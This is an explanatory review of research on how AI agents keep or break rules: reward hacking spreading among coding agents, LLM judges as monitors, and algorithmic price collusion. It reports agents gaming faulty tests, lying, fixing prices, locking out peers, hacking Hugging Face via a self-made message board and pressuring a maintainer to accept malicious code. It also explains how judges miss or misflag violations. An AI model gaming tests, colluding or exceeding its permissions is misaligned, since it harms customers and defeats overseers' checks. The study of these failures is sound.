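An agent that keeps its promises also has to know when a promise no longer applies. If a caterer's agent has promised lunch to a customer, only that customer can release it from the promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested this in group chats and found two opposite errors. Smaller models kept a promise even after the person they had made it to released them from it. Larger models and those that reason at length dropped a promise when anyone in the chat told them to, so a competitor could cancel the lunch. Nearly all of the models also revived a promise when a bystander told them to. Telling the models who has the right to release a promise made them less likely to defer to the wrong person. An agent can also keep its own record of which promises are still in force.

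Some agents make promises they could never have kept, which *Empty Commitments* (2026) distinguishes from promises they could have kept but broke. An agent might promise to check on an order tomorrow when no software will start it again then. A customer who relies on that promise loses as much as if the agent could have kept it, but the agent gains nothing by breaking it, so a penalty wouldn't help. The agent needs an accurate account of what it can do, or a tool that lets it do what it promised.

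Breaking a rule can also be the right thing to do. Yehia and colleagues simulated traffic in which agents sometimes had to cross against a red light to escape a fire. Before breaking a rule, an agent had to judge whether obeying would cause real harm, whether the violation was as small as possible, and whether there was a lawful alternative. If the resulting score fell below a threshold, the agent had to obey, even if breaking the rule was convenient or many others were jaywalking. Agents with this check broke only the rule that blocked their escape and obeyed it again once the fire was over. Without the check, they made errors like those of ordinary language-model agents. An agent that crossed against the light to escape the fire would score worse on a test that only counts violations.

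### Possible explanations

Instructions explain part of this behaviour. The clearest evidence comes from ContractSim, where telling models not to be the first to breach sharply reduced breaches. In Project Deal, instructions about bargaining style had little effect, so it may matter more whether an instruction addresses the rule itself. An instruction to make as much money as possible can't fully explain the lying in Vending-Bench, since GPT-6 Astra had the same goal and didn't lie.

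Such differences between models under the same instructions suggest that training is the cause. The change in Opus 4.8's training is the best evidence, because Anthropic had identified particular kinds of training as the cause before it removed them. However, the two versions compared may have differed in other ways. The case also suggests that developers may face a trade-off, because training an agent to resist being cheated may also teach it to cheat. Anderson expects a similar problem with training that makes agents compete, which could teach them to exploit others.

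In the experiment with three programming agents, many of the violations began with a misunderstanding. Each agent saw its work disappear and mistook this for an attack, when the others were only following their own instructions. Anthropic thinks the older models kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider what the others were trying to do. Better information, such as a notice that two other agents were working on the same program, might have prevented some of these conflicts. It would not stop an agent such as Fable 5, which fixed prices even though it knew this was illegal.

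The similarity of agents' choices better explains the size of a failure than its cause. The job queue would have kept working if only one agent among many had been impatient. Agents with different instructions, histories and underlying models should behave less alike, and Anthropic expects this outside the laboratory. But many agents will still share a model if most companies buy them from the same few developers.

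### From simulations to deployment

A game with no real victims may reveal little about how agents behave at work, and some of the models' own reasoning raised this point. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. This reasoning may make an agent behave worse in a test than it would with real customers. Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated in its reasoning about what punishments the designers had programmed into the simulation, which could make it behave better. Because awareness of a simulation can make behaviour better or worse, researchers can't correct for it by assuming that agents are always more honest at work, or always less honest.

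The games also leave out much of what restrains people in business. Vending-Bench has no court, and reporting a rival never led to a penalty. Shi and colleagues' agents would never meet again. A selfish human would break rules under these conditions too, so the results are better evidence of what agents might do without enforcement than of how often they will do it in a company that checks their work.

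The objection is weaker against the experiment with three programming agents. The agents had ordinary software tasks and no instruction to beat anyone, and Anthropic designed the experiment after seeing similar behaviour in real use. But the researchers deliberately created the conflict and gave the agents enough control over the shared machine to lock one another out. Both conditions may be uncommon in a company that assigns tasks carefully and restricts what each agent can change.

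Agents have also broken rules by targeting people and companies outside their tests. Anderson reports that OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, partly by coordinating through a message board they had set up. In another cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 pressured a volunteer who maintains open-source software to accept malicious code. Both cases involved agents working on hacking tasks, and OpenAI had turned off its monitoring and made its model less likely to refuse. The cases show that agents can break rules outside a simulated game, but not how often an agent that orders lunch or sells a bicycle would do so. To estimate that, researchers would need records of ordinary transactions, including the many in which nothing went wrong.

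## How one agent's violation leads others to break the rule

During the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. Anderson reports that agents also used exploits others had shared. An agent that sees a violation succeed can learn both that others break the rule and how to break it. It is unclear how strongly these agents influenced one another, because they probably wouldn't have found their shared message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The others' example may only have given them an excuse.

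On Bicchieri's account, people follow a norm only while they expect enough others to follow it, so one violation can set off many. Suppose ten captains share a fishing ground. The first overfishes whatever the others do, the second overfishes once one other captain has, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten end up overfishing. If the second captain overfished only after three others had, the first would be the only one to overfish, even though nothing about the other nine captains had changed.

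### What people do when others break rules

In psychology, the descriptive norm is what most people do in a situation, and the injunctive norm is what most people approve of. These correspond roughly to Bicchieri's empirical and normative expectations. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, tested the influence of descriptive norms by leaving handbills on car windscreens in a hospital garage. When the researchers covered the floor with litter, 41% of drivers dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% when the floor was clean.

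In the littered garage, 54% of drivers who had just seen another person drop a handbill littered, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. In the clean garage, 6% of those who had seen it littered, compared with 14% of those who hadn't. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the pattern suggests that a lone violator can draw attention to how well everyone else behaves. A 2021 replication described in FORRT's teaching text *Social Norms* also found that the state of the surroundings mattered, but in that study even a single piece of litter could lead people to break the norm.

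Violations may also spread from one rule to another. *The Spreading of Disorder* (Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg, 2008) found that 69% of cyclists in a Dutch alley littered when there was graffiti on the walls, compared with 33% when the walls were clean. Graffiti on a postbox raised the share of passers-by who stole an envelope containing €5 from 13% to 27%. A 2014 critique, *Broken windows mediocre methods and substandard statistics*, criticised the study for confounding factors and possible observer bias. *Revisiting Broken Windows* (Volker, 2017) repeated and extended the study with 84 field experiments involving 12,528 people. The effect was smaller than in the original study and varied with the neighbourhood and the person.

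### Cheating in teams of coding agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The design and predictions for each experiment were fixed in advance. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs. An agent that couldn't complete the task was supposed to stop and explain why.

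Agents that passed the faulty test had cheated, usually by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input. This is a form of reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, even if it cheated. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

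Cheating began in these teams without any planted example. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received that sentence, 44% cheated. Among agents in teams with an empty record and no such sentence, 6% cheated.

In later experiments, Vaid planted cheats in the record and varied how many there were. Most of the increase came from the first one.

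| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

### Permission and demonstration

When one agent's cheat is accepted, other agents could take it as permission, because it suggests that whoever runs the system tolerates cheating. It could also show them a method that works where every honest solution fails.

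The best evidence that agents treat acceptance of a violation as permission comes from experiments that showed them the same code with different labels. They copied it far more often when it was labeled "accepted" than when it was labeled "rejected" or had no label. The sentence about acceptance also increased cheating among agents who had seen no code to copy. In their written reasoning, agents often cited the acceptance as their reason for cheating. A note in the record that the test was faulty reduced cheating from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

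Permission can't fully explain the copying, because many agents also copied cheats labelled as rejected. These agents may have learned the method, or only that a teammate was willing to break the rule. Vaid better isolated the effect of the method by showing agents working alone a snippet of cheating code without saying where it came from. Cheating rose from 4 in 60 agents to 12 in 60. Attributing the snippet to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no further difference, which is evidence against permission as the explanation. The code itself also mattered. In a later experiment, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat written by another agent, but only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters.

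In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) tested what happens when agents hear about a cheat without seeing the code. They gave each of 1,260 agents a scripted teammate, again on tasks with one faulty test. When the teammate said nothing, 62.9% of agents cheated. When the teammate said that it had written the expected answer into its code and that everyone did so, 66.2% cheated. When the teammate said that it had left the test failing and explained why in its report, 55.7% cheated.

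These effects look small compared with Vaid's, but the message had little room to increase cheating. The instructions told every agent that its task would be accepted once all tests passed, much like the sentence that prompted cheating in Vaid's experiments. They also forbade editing the test file but didn't explicitly forbid hard-coding the expected answer. GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated, usually before the teammate had posted anything. The message had a larger effect on DeepSeek V4 Pro agents, most of which had not yet cheated when it arrived. Their cheating rate was 78% with a silent teammate, 98% with a cheating one and 45% with an honest one.

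Agents also adopted the cheating teammate's excuse. Among those that cheated, 13.7% called cheating normal or common practice after the teammate's message, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent. One wrote that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites", although it had heard this from only one teammate.

News of a peer's violation can make agents less likely to follow a rule, but it can also make them more likely to comply if they learn that the peer was punished. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), purchasing agents had to choose between certified suppliers, which an environmental regulation favoured, and uncertified ones that cost about half as much. Any agent could see how to break the regulation without a peer's example. News that a peer had escaped an audit significantly reduced compliance in only two of the twelve models, by 41 percentage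 points for Nemotron 3 Super and 28 for Grok 4.1 Fast. News that a peer had paid a fine raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92% where enforcement was otherwise weak.

### Differences between models

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat in Vaid's experiments. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. In Ozer and colleagues' teams, neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor Claude Sonnet 5.5 ever cheated, although more than 90% of these agents read the cheating teammate's message.

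Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found a different ordering with older models. They trained small models to cheat, then gave the code those models wrote to other agents as reference material for new tasks. When shown ten examples from the more influential of two such models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%.

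A low cheating rate can mean that a model declines to cheat or that it fails to recognise or reproduce the method. The rate may also depend on how many attempts the model gets. GPT-5.5 went on to cheat in about a quarter of the cases where its first attempt failed and it received the error report. A test that allowed only one attempt would have missed this. The two studies used different cheats and different versions of the models, so they don't show that one developer's models are generally more resistant than another's.

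### How far a cheat spreads

Vaid also placed agents in 12 networks of 256. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours but no labels. Every network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that submitted honest code. On one programming problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

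On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so a visible cheat doesn't spread on every task. Agents can also cheat without a cheater to copy. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none of those with an empty record did.

Hu and colleagues derive a condition for when cheating grows. Suppose each agent sees *k* solutions that passed the tests in the previous round, and a small share *x* of them are cheats. The chance of seeing a cheat is about *kx*. If an agent that sees one then cheats successfully with probability θ, about *kθx* of all attempts are successful cheats. If honest attempts pass with probability *u*, the share of cheats among the solutions passed on to the next round is about

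*kθx/u*.

Cheating therefore grows from a low level if *kθ/u* is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less than 1. With five visible solutions (*k* = 5) and θ = 0.1, the ratio is about 0.6 on an easy task where 80% of honest attempts pass (*u* = 0.8), and 2.5 on a hard one where 20% pass (*u* = 0.2). Honest solutions reduce the share of cheats among the visible solutions only if enough of them pass. In Vaid's tasks, no honest solution could pass the faulty test.

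The formula assumes θ is constant, but cheats can become more persuasive as they spread. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard tasks, later agents added more convincing comments to justify the cheat, and cheating increased. Hu and colleagues also found that several models in charge of assigning work favoured the agent that cheated, because they judged it partly by its record of passing tests. Where agents share their code, giving more work to the cheating agent exposes the others to more cheats.

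### Warnings from honest agents

A warning can limit the spread if it comes early enough. When one of Vaid's agents posted in the team chat that the test was faulty and that the rules forbade exploiting it, cheating fell from 64% to 21%. A message from the cheater recommending the cheat had no effect. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

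The record in these experiments didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted. When the record did mark it as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% of agents given the same warning about an unmarked cheat. The warning's placement also mattered, and it made almost no difference when an honest agent wrote it in the record above its own code.

Warnings may work better still if the principal gives them before the agents meet. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that prompt the agents who adopt them to spread them. One agent in a team of six programmers tried to convert the others to a cause, such as protecting whales or the supremacy of AI. Harmful causes generally spread less well than harmless ones, and the Claude and GPT models tested didn't adopt AI supremacy. A brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune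 to conversion. The same warning might be less effective against cheating, because a cheat lets a coding agent pass a test it would otherwise fail, whereas adopting a cause didn't help these agents with their work.

### Catching a violation after others have seen it

Catching cheats doesn't always stop other agents from cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw the cheats in the record, nearly always labelled as rejected, and 59 of these 172 agents (about a third) also cheated.

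Correcting a mistaken acceptance only partly helps. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, cheating fell from 96% to 68%. Keizer and colleagues similarly warn that once disorder has spread in a city, removing graffiti may no longer be enough.

The influence can also carry over to the next task. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the record for one problem cheated on the next problem 70% of the time, even though its record was empty, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen a cheat and 32% if it had not. Starting a new session may remove most of the influence, but the operator would also lose any useful context missing from the notes.

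Checking work before other agents can see it would be safer. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. Hu and colleagues found that reviewers reduced the number of cheats in the final code, but even those that let almost none through also rejected genuine solutions. Holding back all work until a reviewer approves it would therefore take time and lose some good code. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might have fewer drawbacks, but Vaid hasn't tested whether it stops cheating from spreading. Deletion would also do little against agents already determined to cheat. OpenAI once cleared its agents' message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again.

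## Checking what an agent did against a stated rule

To decide whether an agent broke a rule, a monitor needs a clear statement of the rule and a record of what the agent did. Some rules need no monitor because the software prevents agents from breaking them.

### Blocking violations or responding to them

Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum (2007), in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, use the term "regimentation" for making it impossible to break a rule. For example, an online shop can prevent buyers from taking goods without paying by shipping nothing until they have approved the payment. The alternative is enforcement, which leaves agents able to break the rule and specifies what happens if they do. A chess program regiments the rules of chess by blocking illegal moves, such as moving a rook diagonally. In a tournament, a player can make that move, and the referee orders the player to take it back.

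Regimentation prevents harm instead of punishing it, so it works even on an agent that no penalty would deter. But it can slow down everyone who would have complied anyway. Grossi and colleagues give the example of a courier who must wait while each recipient opens the parcel and checks that the contents are intact. Nobody would end up with damaged goods, but deliveries would take much longer and recipients would always have to be home.

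Designers also have to foresee every exception. Criado (2018), in *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems*, considers a house where nobody may open a window while the air conditioning is on. Locking the windows would guarantee compliance, but it would also stop people from opening one to let out smoke.

A good agent should sometimes break a rule. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot guide dog that has to obey its owner's commands. The owner hears that the pedestrian light is green and tells the robot to go forward. The robot detects a car running the red light and moves back instead. If its designers had made disobedience impossible, the robot would have led its owner in front of the car.

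Regimentation also removes evidence about whether agents would follow the rules voluntarily. A chess player who could cheat but doesn't gives the opponent a reason to trust them, and that reason disappears if a program blocks illegal moves. Similarly, when a platform deducts payments automatically, an agent hasn't shown that it would pay without the platform.

Enforcement lets some harm happen before anyone responds, and it requires further rules. Grossi and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that a transplant organisation must not use racial data to allocate organs. Under a second rule, inspectors must carry out random checks every two months, and under a third, a hospital caught using such data must pay a fine. The inspectors may neglect their duties, so someone has to check them as well. Grossi and colleagues thought that software would need only one level of checking, since designers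 could program a referee to act exactly as the rules require. They added that this might change, and that assumption no longer holds if the referee is a language model that makes mistakes.

Someone also has to pay for the monitoring. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and Kash, 2016) describes a scheme in which agents pay tokens to use a service, and those tokens reward other agents for monitoring them. The scheme doesn't rely on fines, which an agent could avoid by leaving and returning under another name. In some settings it deters every violation, and in others the designer can make violations as rare as they like but not eliminate them.

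A compromise is to check each action just before it takes effect. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, built a system that works out what an action would change in an organisation's records, then allows it, blocks it or asks for clarification. Its verdicts were correct in 93.0% of cases. The system is meant for violations that an agent can't recognise because it lacks the relevant facts. For example, an agent might send a client a confidential file because it saw no sign that the file was confidential. A check with access to that fact could prevent the mistake, but a penalty wouldn't.

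### Rules that a program can check

Researchers on normative multi-agent systems have studied how to write rules for software agents since long before language models existed. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) uses the term for systems in which norms affect individual and collective behaviour. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) gives each rule four parts: a condition that brings it into force, the behaviour it requires or forbids, a deadline and a sanction.

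A prohibition forbids something from the moment a condition holds until a deadline, while an obligation requires something before the deadline. Researchers also use commitments, which specify a debtor, a creditor, a condition and the result the debtor promises the creditor.

| | Example | Comes into force | Violated if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Do not exceed 60 mph between junctions 1 and 3 | The car passes junction 1 | The car exceeds 60 mph before junction 3 |
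| Obligation | Pay within 30 minutes of delivery | The food arrives | 30 minutes pass without payment |
| Commitment | The caterer promises the customer lunch by noon in return for a deposit | The customer pays the deposit | Noon passes without lunch |

Naming the creditor lets the monitor identify who can release the debtor. Slavkovik and colleagues mention Custard, a language by Chopra and Singh for specifying how to work out from stored events whether a norm is inactive, in force, satisfied or violated.

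### One log, line by line

Suppose a customer's agent has to pay for each order within 30 minutes of delivery. Alechina, Dastani and Logan describe a procedure in which a monitor goes through the record in order. At each point it checks whether a new obligation has arisen. If one is outstanding, it checks whether the customer has paid and, if not, whether the deadline has come.

| Time | Log entry | What the monitor concludes |
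|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The customer orders lunch and coffee | No obligation, since nothing has arrived |
| 12:10 | Lunch arrives | An obligation to pay for lunch **arises**, due by 12:40 |
| 12:25 | Coffee arrives | An obligation to pay for coffee **arises**, due by 12:55 |
| 12:31 | The customer pays for lunch | The obligation for lunch is **met** |
| 12:55 | *No entry* | The obligation for coffee is **violated** |
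| 12:58 | The customer pays for coffee | The debt is gone, but the violation remains |
| 13:05 | The customer orders and pays for cake | No obligation, since the cake hasn't arrived |
| 13:20 | Cake arrives | An obligation to pay for cake **arises** and is **met** at once |

The violation happens when the log has no entry, so the monitor needs a clock as well as the log. A monitor that runs only when a new entry appears would detect the violation three minutes late, or never if the customer did nothing more.

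The monitor also has to track each order separately. If it recorded only whether the customer owed something, the payment for lunch at 12:31 would appear to settle the bill for coffee too. The rule should require that the customer has paid by the deadline. If it required payment after delivery, the monitor would report a violation when a customer paid early, as with the cake.

Every conclusion in the table depends on the log being accurate. If the caterer reports the coffee as delivered at 12:25 when it arrived at 12:35, the monitor finds a violation even though the customer paid on time.

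### What a monitor cannot decide

A monitor may lack some of the facts a rule depends on. Alechina, Dastani and Logan therefore allow three verdicts: violated, not violated and undefined. The monitor returns "violated" or "not violated" only if that verdict would be correct for every course of events that fits its observations.

One example is a road with a 60 mph limit, where cars travel at 60, 70 or 80 mph and a camera detects only whether a car is going faster than 70. The camera can show that a car at 80 is speeding. It can't distinguish a car at 60, which is within the limit, from one at 70, which is over it, so the verdict on both is undefined.

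One solution is to enforce a weaker rule that the monitor can always check. With this camera, the weaker rule forbids driving faster than 70. Anyone who breaks it has also broken the original rule, so no driver gets an undeserved fine, but drivers at 70 are not fined. Alechina, Dastani and Logan give a method for finding the weaker rule that misses the fewest violations without causing any false accusations.

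The same approach works for the coffee. Suppose the monitor has the time of each order, but the bank reports only the date of each payment. A payment dated the same day could have been made at 12:50 or at 18:00, so the monitor can't determine whether it was on time. A payment dated the next day is certainly late. The monitor can therefore enforce only a rule to pay by the end of the day, and an agent can exploit this to pay several hours late without risk.

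A monitor can also use the actions it observes to reconstruct ones it missed, with methods proposed in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015). For example, if a thermostat works only while the air conditioning is on, a monitor that detects someone adjusting the thermostat can infer that somebody must have turned the air conditioning on.

The remaining option is to observe more, which costs money. In Criado's example, a device that monitors the air conditioning and thermostat costs 5 and a window sensor costs 1, with a budget of 5. The rules forbid anyone to adjust the thermostat, or to open a window while the air conditioning is on. The window sensor is useless by itself because it doesn't show whether the air conditioning was on. The other device detects every thermostat adjustment. Checking the window rule requires both, which would cost 6 and exceed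 the budget. Criado's method chooses sensors by weighing their cost against the violations and acts of compliance they would reveal.

For AI agents, the most important gap is often between what an agent tells a customer and what it does with its tools. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to pose as a customer and look for violations by a flight-booking agent. In one conversation, the customer named a destination but no departure airport. The agent's reply correctly asked for the airport and showed no sign of a violation, but the agent also ran a search without it, which broke a rule about complete searches.

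A complete log may also fail to show whether an agent would follow a rule if the rule never applied. In another conversation, the simulated customer repeatedly asked for eight seats, and the agent never booked any. The log contained no violation of the passenger limit, but also no evidence that the agent would have respected it. Other violations, such as price fixing, appear only when a monitor compares the records of several agents.

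### Language models as judges

Many rules set requirements that a program can't easily check. Alechina, Dastani and Logan mention a university that requires lecturers to return proper feedback by a deadline. A program can confirm that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text, but not that the feedback is good. A language model can judge the feedback's quality.

Models do well when someone has already described the situation clearly. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five older models on 30 short stories about everyday norms, such as queueing and not littering. The models answered 95.33% of the questions about the stories correctly, and 83.58% when comic strips replaced the text. They did worst on stories in which someone scolds bystanders for failing to punish a violator.

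A violation can be harder to spot in an agent's record than in a hundred-word story about someone who drops litter, because the record can be much longer and the violation may be a missing step. In the flight-booking study, ordinary code could check 16 of the 20 rules. A language model judged compliance with the other four, one of which required the agent to get explicit confirmation before changing a booking.

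Two of the researchers checked 208 of these judgements by hand. They found violations in 20% of the cases, whereas the model reported them in 77%. The model gave 121 false positives, missed four violations, and agreed with the researchers only 39.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.084 between the model and the researchers' shared verdict, and 0.985 between the two researchers. This suggests the cases were not hard to agree on, at least for two people who had worked on the same project.

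The errors also increased when Mishra and colleagues rewarded their simulated customer for finding violations. During one training run, the number of supposed failures to obtain confirmation rose from 133 to 302, but a fixed test in code confirmed none of them. The simulated customer had learned to produce conversations that the judge wrongly flagged as violations. An agent trained to avoid being flagged might similarly learn to commit violations that the judge misses.

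A judge's accuracy depends heavily on its instructions and on how much of the run it is given. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took correct runs of a customer-support agent and inserted one fault into each, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. A 14-billion-parameter model given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply wrongly flagged 33 of 100 correct runs. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged none of those correct runs and caught all 200 faults that had left the reply unchanged.

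The judge given only the reply still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on their type. It couldn't have detected them, because the replies were identical to those in the correct runs, and it flagged the correct versions just as often. A detection rate is therefore of little use unless the tester also reports how often the judge flags the same cases without the violation.

Even the more careful judge tended to overlook promises that the agent had invented in its reply. Mohammadi used four such sentences, and the judge caught one of them every time but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. A smaller model with the same instructions wrongly flagged all 100 correct runs.

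Rewording a rule can also change the verdict on the same behavior, even when the rule's meaning stays the same. According to *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), such rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the variation seen when a judge evaluates the same text twice. Between 18% and 43% of all changed verdicts were on unambiguous cases. A new layout affected verdicts about as much as a real change in the rule.

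### False accusations when violations are rare

When few agents break a rule, even a fairly accurate monitor is wrong about most of the agents it flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 agents break the rule, and a monitor catches 90% of violators but wrongly flags 5% of compliant agents. It flags 18 violators and 49 compliant agents, so only 27% of the agents it flags broke the rule.

A monitor's accusations are less likely to be correct when fewer agents break the rule. If 20% of the agents were violators, the same monitor would make 180 correct accusations and 40 false ones, so 82% would be correct.

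A second check can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first. Suppose it has the same error rates.

| Who stands accused | Violators caught (of 20) | Compliant agents accused (of 980) | Correct accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone the first check flags | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Only agents that both checks flag | 16 | 2 | 87% |
| Anyone that either check flags | 20 | 96 | 17% |

Accusing an agent only when both checks flag it removes nearly all the false accusations but misses about two more violators. It also takes little extra work, since the second check only needs to be run on the 67 agents that the first one flagged. Accusing every agent that either check flags catches almost every violator but nearly doubles the number of false accusations.

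These gains disappear if both checks make the same mistakes. If the second check is a copy of the first and misreads the same records, all 49 compliant agents remain under suspicion. Asking one model several times is close to using a copy. Mohammadi took the majority verdict of three runs of the careful judge, which cost more and brought no measurable improvement. A second check is more likely to be independent if it uses different evidence, such as a bank record in a dispute over payment.

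The false positive rate also has to be very low, and small tests can't show that it is. Mohammadi's careful judge flagged none of 100 correct runs, but its true false positive rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs contained a fault, only 55% of the runs it flagged would be faulty. For the judge that saw only the reply, the figure would be 9%.

Repeated checks make a false accusation more likely. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of compliant transactions and its errors are independent, an agent that complies in all of 20 transactions still has a 64% chance of being accused at least once. This is another reason to start with mild sanctions, as the communities Ostrom studied did.

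### Different kinds of disobedience

Even when an accusation is correct, someone must still decide how to respond. The guide dog and the customer who paid late for the coffee both broke a rule. Slavkovik and colleagues propose that institutions find out why an agent broke a rule before deciding on a sanction. They use "disobedience" for intentional violations and distinguish four types.

| Type | Example | Response |
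|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner | Sanction the agent and consider better monitoring |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger needs urgent medical care | Record the violation and waive the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post banned images, such as breast self-examinations, to change a platform's rules | Sanction them, but consider whether the rule should change |
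| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show off that fines don't matter | Sanction the agent, ignore it as a call for reform and review whether the sanctions work |

Unintentional violations are a separate category and warrant a milder response, and perhaps a clearer explanation of the rule. An example is an agent sending a confidential file because nothing marked it as confidential.

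The proposal has three stages:

1. **Monitor.** The institution works out which rules applied and whether the agent broke any. If the agent's reasons are missing or contradict the record, it investigates before going on. It then waives the sanction if the agent has a justification that holds up and that its policy accepts.
2. **Classify.** It assigns every other violation to one type. An agent with a valid excuse, such as not knowing the relevant facts, acted unintentionally. Civil disobedience requires an open protest and a willingness to accept the sanction. Trolling requires signs that the agent wants attention and punishment. Everything else counts as direct disobedience.
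3. **Respond.** Each type leads to its own procedure, and the institution records any later change of classification.

Waiving a sanction doesn't erase the violation. The record still shows that the taxi exceeded the speed limit and why the sanction was waived. Because excused violations are recorded too, the institution can see whether the same exception keeps recurring.

The classification has a weak point: it relies partly on what agents say about themselves, and a language model can easily write a plausible justification for a selfish act. Slavkovik and colleagues require at least that a justification be relevant, fit the agent's account and not contradict reliable evidence. For example, a taxi that claims a medical emergency should have driven to a hospital. But a false claim would still pass this test if no evidence contradicted it. Slavkovik and colleagues also recognise "everyone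 does it" as a kind of excuse, and coding agents that cheated after hearing from a cheating teammate gave much the same excuse.

Slavkovik and colleagues analysed examples but didn't build or test the system. They assume that the institution makes no mistakes, and leave the right to contest its decisions to future work. An agent that a monitor wrongly flags has no violation to justify or excuse, so unless the investigation finds the error, the procedure classifies the case as direct disobedience and punishes the agent. In the example with 1,000 agents, this could happen to 49 compliant ones.

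## Detecting agents that collude

A monitor that compares the records of all the sellers can still miss price fixing. Each seller charges a high price and matches its competitors' prices, which is legal if it decides to do so alone. The violation is the arrangement between the sellers, which may not appear in any of their logs.

Collusion is cooperation among some agents that breaks a rule protecting others. The colluders also keep a rule among themselves. Suppose two sellers buy a product for $10, and 100 customers a week buy from whichever seller is cheaper. If the sellers form a cartel whose rule is to charge $15, each sells 50 units and earns $250 a week. A seller that defects by charging $14 sells all 100 units and earns $400 a week until the other responds. If a price war takes them both down to $11, each earns $50 a week.

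This is the quota game again, with T = 400, R = 250 and P = 50. If sellers value each week at 90% of the one before, the threat of a permanent price war deters undercutting as long as the other seller notices at least 8% of price cuts. Sellers that post their prices online can notice all of each other's cuts. So the conditions that help people comply with useful rules, such as lasting identities and observable acts, also help cartels. Customers together pay $400 a week more at $15 than at $11.

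A successful cartel also leaves little evidence of how it works. Its members expect undercutting to start a price war, so nobody undercuts and no price war takes place.

### Sellers that learned to keep prices high

Software can learn to collude without being told to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues simulated sellers that set prices with Q-learning, an algorithm that learns by trial and error what each action is worth in each situation. The sellers learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars. Anagnou and Salge compare the result to a norm, because 1,000 runs with identical settings ended at different prices.

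Companies had good reasons not to use these algorithms, which needed long, costly training and were easy for competitors to exploit. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested language models, which need no extra training to set prices. Each agent had 300 rounds to maximise its long-term profit, and saw all past prices as well as its own sales and profits. The instructions didn't mention collusion or that the competitor was a program, and the agents couldn't exchange messages.

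Pairs of these agents quickly and consistently reached prices above the competitive level. Small differences in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Agents reminded that long-term profit was the goal earned close to what a monopolist would. Agents told that a lower price could sell more units set lower prices, though still above the competitive level.

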